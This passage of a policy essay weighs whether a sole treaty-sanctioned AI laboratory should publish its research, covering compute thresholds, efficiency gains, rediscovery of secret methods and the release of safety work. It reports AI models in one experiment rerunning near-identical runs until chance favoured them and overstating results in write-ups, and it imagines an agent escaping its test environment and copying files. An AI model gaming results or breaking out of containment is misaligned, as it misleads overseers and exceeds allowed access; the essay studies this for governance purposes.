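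Researchers measure a quantity called effective compute, which is the computing a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. A treaty can limit the computing, but every published improvement raises the multiplier.

### How long would a threshold hold?

The answer depends on how far the computing an ability needs exceeds the permitted limit, and on how quickly efficiency improves. If the ability needs *G* times the permitted computing and efficiency improves *r*-fold each year, the ability comes within the limit after log *G* / log *r* years.

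If efficiency triples every year, an ability that needs a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, the threshold in Forethought's plan, will need a thousandth of that computing in about 6.3 years. Anyone could then produce it with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within MAGIC's limit. If the laboratory keeps its methods secret and outsiders' efficiency therefore improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the same fall takes about 17 years. Secrecy delays outsiders by more than a decade in this example, but 17 years is still less than the 20 for which ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence.

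A training run a thousand times smaller is much harder for an inspector to detect. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 290,000 of these chips for 100 days, in a data centre visible in satellite images. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 290 chips for the same period, and they would fit in one room.

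One remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve, as the MAGIC proposal expects. But if efficiency triples every year, MAGIC's limit would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP after 6.3 years, and a single H100 can do that much in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that to catch training to a fixed level of ability, monitors must cover more and more hardware, or cover a lot from the start. It adds that hardware improvements give about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together with a yearly tripling in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given ability almost fourfold a year.

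Asking for a sudden cut to the threshold could also reveal that the laboratory had found a much more efficient method, and roughly how good it was. If the laboratory didn't ask, the threshold would be out of date as soon as anyone else found the method. States could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on a schedule of regular cuts, but they would have to guess how fast efficiency would improve.

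### How fast is efficiency improving?

The yearly tripling in the example matches a much-cited 2024 estimate for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives that estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The slow rate that the example attributes to secrecy is therefore at the bottom of the range for the actual world, where plenty of research was published.

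Most later estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six, or nine if it counts only the most efficient models of their time. The review's best guess is ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, though its overall guess is nearer 20. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6 times a year from algorithms alone, with training data and model size held fixed.

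The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, and because models soon reach the maximum score on the tests researchers use to compare them. The estimates also measure different things. A treaty's drafters should care most about the estimates for catching up to an ability that someone else already has, since a violator would try to do that. Those estimates are the highest.

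The table applies some of these rates to the example. The last column assumes that secrecy removes the same share of the yearly gain as in the example, about 63 percent on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain in efficiency if the laboratory publishes | Years until a 10²⁷ ability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years if secrecy slows progress as in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 14.7 | 39.8 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 17.0 |
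| 6 times | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Secrecy multiplies the waiting time by the same factor in every row, so it adds the fewest years when progress is fast. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, it would add about five years.

### How much of the gain comes from published work?

Nobody has directly measured how publishing capability research would affect a laboratory's monopoly. The closest evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of computing power, efficiency improvements that spread across the field, and efficiency advantages that particular developers kept. Shared progress cut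 the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of three to four per year. Some developers were also far more efficient than others. Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much from its computing as a typical small developer.

A violator working below the threshold would want to make small models as capable as possible, so the most relevant result is for the smallest models that could reach a modest score. Among the major developers, the computing needed for such models fell about fiftyfold over the period, with shared and company-specific methods contributing roughly equally. If "shared" meant "published", ending publication would halve outsiders' progress and double the time in the example to about 12.6 years.

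But shared methods also spread when engineers change jobs, when one company trains a model on the output of another company's, and when several teams have the same idea. Ending publication would not stop any of that. Secret algorithms also don't account for all the company-specific gains. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the comparison, by shrinking one of its larger models and retraining it to imitate the original. This technique, called distillation, makes a small model seem to need less computing than it did, because the count usually leaves out the computing used to train the larger model. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from distillation and better training data, and less from new algorithms than people assumed. If so, the sole laboratory could classify every paper and still help outsiders build more efficient models by letting them collect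 its models' answers in bulk.

The laboratory would also be only one source of new methods. Under most of the proposals, researchers elsewhere could still study small models and publish what they found. Secrecy at the laboratory would withhold only its own contribution, which might be large because it would employ many of the best people and have most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also restricts outside research. That would slow progress more, but it would take away much more scientific freedom.

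Some methods also improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older kind of network it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern Transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of leading models in 2023, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gains the study measured, on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, because the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

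If most important methods behave like this, publishing them is less dangerous than the simple example implies, because they help someone with a small run less than they help the laboratory. A paper on keeping 200,000 chips working together would be little use to someone who could hide only 300. However, outsiders would also struggle to discover such methods, because small experiments would not show how valuable they were. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small tests and fail in large ones. A list of the ideas that had worked at full scale would therefore be one of the most useful things the laboratory could give a violator, even if every idea on it was already public.

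### Would publication help attackers more than defenders?

The standard framework for this question comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which predates today's leading models. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics cited a principle from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws so that everyone can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe examined when that principle holds.

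Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Within a publication, the scientific idea is most useful to experts who nearly found it themselves, the code to less skilled users, and the model weights to anyone who can't afford the training. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good defence exists, and they can put that defence in place cheaply.

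Publishing software flaws does well on these tests. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. Publishing nuclear engineering research does badly, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed AI research between the two. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The obvious defence is to stop trusting familiar voices, but that would be a considerable loss in itself.

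A monopoly would weaken the case for publishing capability research on most of these tests. Without large training runs, outsiders would be less likely to find the laboratory's methods independently, so more of them would be in the Goldilocks zone, able to use a published method but unlikely to discover it. This group would include the most likely violators, governments with good engineers and a few thousand hidden chips. The laboratory itself would be the best-equipped defender, and it would already have the method. Hospitals, banks and software companies would need to know what kinds of attack to expect, but they could learn that from test results without learning how to train the model behind the attack. Publication would still have one real benefit, because more efficient training would also make lawful defensive systems cheaper, such as programs that look for flaws in software.

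A monopoly also removes scientists' common excuse that publishing a risky result does little harm because another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. For research above the threshold, the sole laboratory would be the whole field, so its own rule would determine whether a result became public, at least until someone leaked or rediscovered it.

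The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out how openness benefits science, the economy and public oversight. A finding that fails its tests could still be worth publishing for those benefits.

### What becomes of the race?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world with many competing developers and worried mainly that openness would bring them closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. A developer with a small lead can't pause for long without losing it. If a new system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a developer that is three months ahead must either skip some of the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system slower presents the same choice.

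A treaty with a sole laboratory is designed to remove this competitive pressure, and if it worked perfectly, Bostrom's main argument against openness would no longer apply. The laboratory could pause for months or years because nobody else would be allowed to continue. In practice, it would still need a lead over anyone who might break the treaty. If it published its methods, that lead would depend only on having more computing power, so the treaty would depend on chip controls and inspections. Keeping the methods secret would provide some protection if inspectors missed a data centre.

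The lead would be hardest to maintain during a long pause of the kind MAGIC's rules require. Outsiders could absorb everything already published while the laboratory produced nothing new. Bostrom also argues that when many groups build on shared knowledge and have enough hardware, a small team can win by adding the final idea. If each group had to make every discovery itself, large groups would have a much bigger advantage. A covert programme would be a small team, so it would benefit more from open methods than a large, well-funded rival would.

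Bostrom argues that openness also has a political advantage, because it makes one developer less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. The fear of this would be stronger under a monopoly, but published algorithms would do less to relieve it, since nobody else could lawfully train a competing model above the threshold. Member states would learn more about whether the laboratory was abusing its position from its plans, its goals and its models' abilities than from its algorithms. Bostrom generally favours openness about goals and governance, and sees mixed effects from openness about abilities. He thinks a project can disclose such things without revealing much technical detail.

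He also considers publishing freely at first and then stopping. Early openness does little harm if the information would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. But a project that can stop publishing whenever it likes has made no real commitment to share. For a sole laboratory, the best time to publish freely may have passed before the treaty takes effect, because states are unlikely to accept such a strict ban unless they think the danger is close.

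### Can outsiders rediscover what the laboratory withholds?

Secrecy achieves little if competent people can work out the missing method for themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a rough idea of how hard that is, although the researchers were AI models. Epoch AI tested whether leading models could invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method that humans had recently discovered and the models had never seen. In this method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

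OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were.

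Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score after partly rebuilding the published method, which suggests that publication helped. But it was also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the paper. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which is a fairer test because the model stayed the same. Fable 5 still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1, which also seemed to know the method, tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

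A method can therefore be hard to reinvent and also hard to use after reading about it. The AI company Prime Intellect saw a similar lack of invention when it gave AI agents a research task without internet access. Some agents did much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the most successful ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. Agents like these depend heavily on published work, so a violator who relied on them would lose a lot if the laboratory stopped publishing, at least until the agents improved, and they are improving fast.

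Human competitors have caught up much more quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. Epoch AI attributes the speed partly to general progress in efficiency and perhaps to a lot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. A laboratory that wanted more than a few months' protection might have to conceal its successes as well as its methods.

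R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights. Epoch AI's (2026) review of 2025 described Chinese open-weight models like it as closing in on American frontier models released only months before. A gap of months doesn't show how long a secret method stays secret, because developers catching up can use published papers, hire competitors' staff and learn from the closed models' answers. The gap also leaves out whatever the leading companies keep for internal use. But if secrecy alone protected a lead for many years, the gap would be longer.

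In a more striking case, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced about two days apart in July 2025 that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached only silver. Neither company had published its new methods in full, so both had most likely been pursuing similar ideas with similar resources. If one had kept quiet, the other would still have shown within days that such models were possible.

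### Does parallel discovery still matter under a monopoly?

All these competitors had advantages that a sole laboratory's rivals would lack. DeepSeek had thousands of chips and could legally train large models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had some of the most capable AI in the world, and their staff read the same papers and sometimes moved between the two companies. A treaty that worked would leave the laboratory without near-equals like these, so the speed at which they repeated each other's work in the past few years probably overstates how quickly outsiders would rediscover the laboratory's methods.

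The difference would take time to appear, however. When the ban began, thousands of people outside the laboratory would know the current methods and have good guesses about what to try next. Many of the laboratory's early findings would be ideas that several companies had already been pursuing, so classifying them would give little protection. Findings from its fifth or tenth year would be much harder to guess, because they would build on experiments that nobody outside had seen. Secrecy could thus become more effective over time, unless the small team with one good idea that Bostrom describes found a route that needed none of those experiments.

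Outsiders would also keep some powerful research tools, because the treaty could stop new training above the threshold but could not recall models people had already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips could use these models to look for more efficient methods, testing each idea in runs too small for an inspector to notice. The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment were poor at this kind of research, though far better than models from a year earlier would have been. Scientists who left the laboratory could also pass on its methods, even if they had signed agreements not to.

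Outsiders are therefore more likely to discover some findings than others. If a method shows its value in small experiments, they will probably find it within a few years, and secrecy would only delay them until then. They may take much longer to find a method whose value appears only in runs that the treaty forbids. The laboratory could estimate which kind of method it has by giving a separate team the tools and computing power available outside, withholding the answer, and seeing how long the team takes to find it. The Nth Country Experiment did much the same for the atomic bomb, but only after the United States had guarded the design for two decades.

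## Can safety and interpretability results be published separately?

A common compromise is to publish safety research and withhold capability research. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2023. According to Wasil and colleagues, it said that it rarely published capability work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The compromise would seem to suit a sole laboratory, which could withhold the papers that would weaken the compute threshold and still publish the ones outsiders most need. But some results improve safety and capability together, and it can be hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

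### Why outsiders would need the safety research

Even under a treaty, companies would still train smaller models, and people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Regulators would have to judge whether these models were safe, and member states would want to check the laboratory's claims about its own models. Published safety methods would help with both.

Publishing safer methods would make them available everywhere, but it would not make developers use them, and developers don't always use the methods they already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to adopt them. The paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI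 companies.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, set out the case for openness in a 2023 post about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a model. They expect that aligning AI with human intentions will take many people combining different approaches. Newcomers can't build on documents that circulate only among friends. Researchers who expect to publish also check their findings more carefully, and readers point out mistakes.

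A comment on the post *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* quotes another argument, that interpretability depends partly on software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The quoted writer would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their own models. A classified tool with a few hundred users would probably improve much more slowly.

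### How a safety result can raise capabilities

A method that makes one system safer can make another more capable, as in the MAGIC proposal's example of the smaller opaque model. For instance, software that people can read might take over most of an opaque model's work, so that the opaque model can be smaller. Someone who read the paper could attach the same software to a full-sized model to make it more capable.

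Hausenloy and colleagues also expect safer designs to perform worse (a "safety tax") and to lose to opaque systems with more computing power. If they are right, few people would copy a complete safe design to gain an advantage. The danger would come from any component that worked just as well outside the design, so the laboratory would need to test the components separately before publishing the whole design.

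Hobbhahn and Chan describe several ways interpretability research could raise capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly or give someone else the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development by letting engineers check sooner whether a model had learned what they wanted. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that an interpretability finding had been a core motivation.

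That finding concerned induction heads, small mechanisms inside Transformers that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears. The mechanism relies on attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares every word with every other. Attention takes much more computation for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

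*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the induction-head finding to test alternatives to attention that need less compute. A small model read a string of symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100 percent, while two existing alternatives scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent, and guessing would score 5. Fu and colleagues concluded that the alternatives were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing distant parts of a text. They designed a new component, H3, to do both, and it also scored 100 percent. On ordinary web text, H3 nearly matched a Transformer of the same size. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for the Transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older alternatives.

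The usual example of interpretability helping capabilities is H3's successor, Hyena. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) say in *Hyena Hierarchy* that they guided its design with tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the tasks harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to identify the properties of attention that a replacement would need. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, proposed later that year keeping some AI safety research open and classifying the rest.

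The claim about Hyena is true, but the measured gain was modest. Hyena matched a Transformer's quality with 20 percent less training compute, in a model of 335 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. That saving is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much compute. If efficiency triples every year, the field makes that much progress in about two and a half months (log 1.25 / log 3 years). Hyena's advantage was much larger for long texts, where its core operation ran up to 100 times faster than attention. Interpretability research supplied only the tests, and Poli and colleagues still had to invent a design that passed them.

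A looser definition of interpretability yields more examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits long study of oddities in attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. It urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If researchers follow that advice, the field's fairly harmless record up to 2023 will be a poor guide to its future results.

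### The 2023 debate about publishing interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their opinions, which differed mainly on whether anyone can understand a model well enough to make it safe without also learning how to make it more capable. A contributor named Lucius thought not. He thought researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, roughly as good as GPT-2, without training it. He expected that much insight to bring huge gains in capability, because engineers had found current designs mostly by guesswork. A commenter who agreed compared the field to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

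On this view, interpretability papers had been safe to publish only because they explained so little. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this likely too. The compromise would then fail when the laboratory most needed it, because the papers most useful for safety would also be the most dangerous to publish.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that real understanding would help both safety and capabilities, but still opposed secrecy. He thought interpretability did far more good than most capability work, and wanted a large field that included academics with no particular interest in safety. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which he saw as an extra reason to publish those methods. One commenter argued that a paper would speed up interpretability much more than capabilities, because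 so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

A monopoly would change some of these arguments. Once large training runs outside the laboratory were illegal, most capabilities researchers who read a finding could not apply it at full scale. The remaining danger would come from people training below the threshold and from states hiding chips. Outside safety researchers would still benefit about as much, which favours publication. But Casper often advised avoiding research that is too risky to publish, and a sole laboratory could not always follow that advice, because states would have founded it to do dangerous research carefully.

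Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing riskier results less widely. A researcher might first send a sensitive finding to a few trusted people, and publish a low-risk one widely. They rate basic insights into how networks learn as the riskiest, because these can lead to new designs. Methods that only detect something inside a model carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. A laboratory would also have reason to withhold details that would mainly help someone defeat its oversight of a model.

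They also warn against relying on experience, because most findings have little effect and a few, such as the Transformer, have enormous effects. If a laboratory published five interpretability papers and nothing bad happened, it would have learned almost nothing about whether to publish a major discovery.

### Can anyone measure the difference?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with data. They suspected that many AI safety tests measured general ability, so that a company could train a bigger model and present its higher "safety" scores as progress, a practice they called safetywashing.

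The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most. Each model's value on that combination became its capabilities score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

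| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
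| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with ordinary capability tests, which had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the top three safety tests were hardly distinct from capability tests, and the researchers concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied had this problem. They also noticed that people tend to count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. A sole laboratory should therefore not release a paper just because its safety department produced it.

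The study is of limited use for deciding what to publish because it compared different models, while a publication decision depends on what a particular method does to one model. More capable models know more facts, so they do better on TruthfulQA, but a training method that made a model more truthful might add nothing to its other abilities. Similarly, Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, may isolate that skill when researchers compare methods on a single model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5 percent.

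The models Ren and colleagues tested are also old, and later studies have mostly looked at what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions when working as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10 percent on Ren and colleagues' scale) between safety and general capability. But it measured capability with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that Ren and colleagues had used as a test of alignment.

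*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the correlation between capability and its measure of misalignment shrank from −0.45 among 21 models to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged close to zero. The developer mattered more than capability, accounting for roughly a third of the variation in safety rankings on one measure and more than half on another, after adjusting for capability.

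In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, more capable agents were generally safer in long computer tasks, especially agents from companies that keep their weights private, though capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

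These results favour publishing at least some safety research. If equally capable models differ in safety depending on who made them, some developers are probably doing something that improves safety without adding much capability, and others could copy it. The studies don't identify what it is, but it might be a training method or just a greater willingness to let the model refuse.

A sole laboratory could test a method directly by training the same model with and without it, using the same amount of computing, and comparing the change in safety with the change in capability. It would need to do this at several model sizes, because a method that adds nothing to a small model may add a lot to a large one. The test would detect direct gains in capability, but it could not show whether a reader would get the idea for something better from the paper, as Fu and colleagues did from the induction-head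 work.

### Which safety topics could rival states share?

A method that adds nothing to capability may still be unsafe to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities in general, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might also expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

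They judged four areas by these risks. Verification means confirming claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
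|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols did best because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification did well because the parties can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations did worse partly because testers try to draw out everything a model can do, and their techniques can be useful in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by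 step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the bomb. Some AI safety results, such as a format for logging what an agent does, could be shared in the same way. A training method usually could not, because it changes the model itself.

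The ratings are judgements about cooperation between particular partners in rival countries, whether governments, companies or universities. That is closer to members-only release than to publication. Publication is safer for one of the risks, that a partner hides a backdoor in verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools as open-source software, with rewards for finding flaws, which would make a backdoor hard to hide. They did not rate interpretability, which is the hardest part of the publication question.

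The Singapore Consensus describes similar topics as "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, and compares them to the aircraft safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its shared priorities include agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, common incident reporting, and hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. It also recommends shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

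It lists risk evaluations among the promising areas and cites Bucknall and colleagues, although they considered evaluations one of the harder areas. The agreement between the two documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several people, including Bucknall, Siddiqui and Bengio, contributed to both. A sole laboratory would have no lawful competitors, so it would hardly matter whether a paper helped competitors. The laboratory would need to consider how the paper could help a government that planned to break the treaty, or a criminal with a downloaded model.

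### Five hard cases

The laboratory can often separate a safety result into parts and release some of them, but calling a result "safety research" doesn't settle whether to publish it.

A tool that locates a model's knowledge of pathogens would help engineers remove that knowledge or notice when the model was using it. Someone else could use the tool to confirm that a model still had the knowledge, or to strengthen that knowledge. The tool would need access to a model's weights, so outsiders could use it on any model they had downloaded but not on the laboratory's own models. The laboratory could publish the general method with a harmless demonstration, such as finding what a model knows about chess openings, and report how reliably it could remove the knowledge. It could withhold the questions used to locate pathogen knowledge, and any map of where a particular downloadable model stores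 the answers, and share these privately with that model's developer. A skilled reader could still adapt the chess version to pathogens, so before releasing it the laboratory should check whether the tool reveals more than a user could learn by removing the model's safeguards and asking it.

Some training methods make a model both more obedient and more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. If the laboratory invented a better version, it could not publish the procedure for improving obedience without also revealing how to improve usefulness. It could still publish the rules it trained the model to follow and evidence of how well the model followed them. To decide whether to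 publish the procedure, it could estimate how many months of ordinary progress the gain in capability represented, as in the Hyena calculation. If the gain represented a few weeks, publication would probably be right, since lawful developers everywhere could then build more controllable models. If it represented a year or more, the laboratory could withhold the training data and settings until outsiders had caught up. Even a small gain would deserve some caution, because an obedient model would also follow instructions from criminals.

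Suppose the laboratory develops a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A reader might learn something about nerve agents from the questions, and a detailed score would help anyone building such a model measure their progress. If the questions became public, developers could also train models to answer or avoid them, which would make the scores less informative. The laboratory could release the purpose of the test, its error rate, the level at which a result counts as dangerous, and whether each model reached that level. Software for running tests is also fairly safe to share, and the UK AI Security Institute already publishes its own, called Inspect. The questions, the model's answers and the techniques for drawing out its full ability should go only to cleared experts. Member states could run the test on their own models in a secure computing environment that hides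 the questions from them.

An incident report is easier to release, because most of the facts useful to outsiders would not help anyone build a stronger model. If one of the laboratory's agents escaped its test environment and copied files from another computer, the laboratory could report when this happened, what harm it did, how staff noticed, which safeguard failed and what the laboratory changed. It could withhold the exact steps the agent took until it had repaired the weakness and warned anyone with the same software, and permanently withhold any details of its defences that would help a thief. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and so miss incidents that the press doesn't cover. They recommend that states agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details. Such an agreement would matter more under a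 monopoly, because the laboratory would otherwise decide for itself which of its failures to report.

A proof of a safety property seems the easiest result to publish, since a proof is of little use unless others can check it. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification, for example that an agent can never send a message outside an approved network. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues considered the existing methods inadequate for language models, but MAGIC's rule of moving on only after proving the last system safe depends on adequate ones. The laboratory should publish the specification and every assumption, because even a flawless proof doesn't make a system safe if it proves the wrong property, and outsiders may notice a danger that the specification left out. The full proof is harder to publish because it might describe the model's design or even its weights.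 The laboratory could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets someone confirm a statement is true without learning anything else. Researchers have already applied such proofs to tests of machine-learning models. If the technique were too slow for a very large model, the laboratory could let inspectors chosen by the member states check the full proof on site and publish their findings.

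## How have decisions to withhold dangerous research been made so far?

United States law makes nuclear information secret until an official releases it, while the country's policy for other basic science leaves results open unless an official classifies them. The founders of a sole laboratory would have to choose one of these defaults or use different ones for different subjects.

### Secret by default, open by default

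The nuclear rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". The category covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, could remove information from the category if it judged that publication would not harm American security. Information in the category was secret even if nobody had classified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". On its face, the rule covers even people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

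This default prevents a dangerous result from getting out while officials are considering it. Its weakness is that officials have little reason to release anything, because they may be blamed for a leak, but hardly anyone will notice a useful paper that never appeared.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* tested the rule. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked his article. Over the next six months other amateurs pieced together a similar account, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of it. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was roughly right. No appeals court decided whether the rule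 can bind a private citizen.

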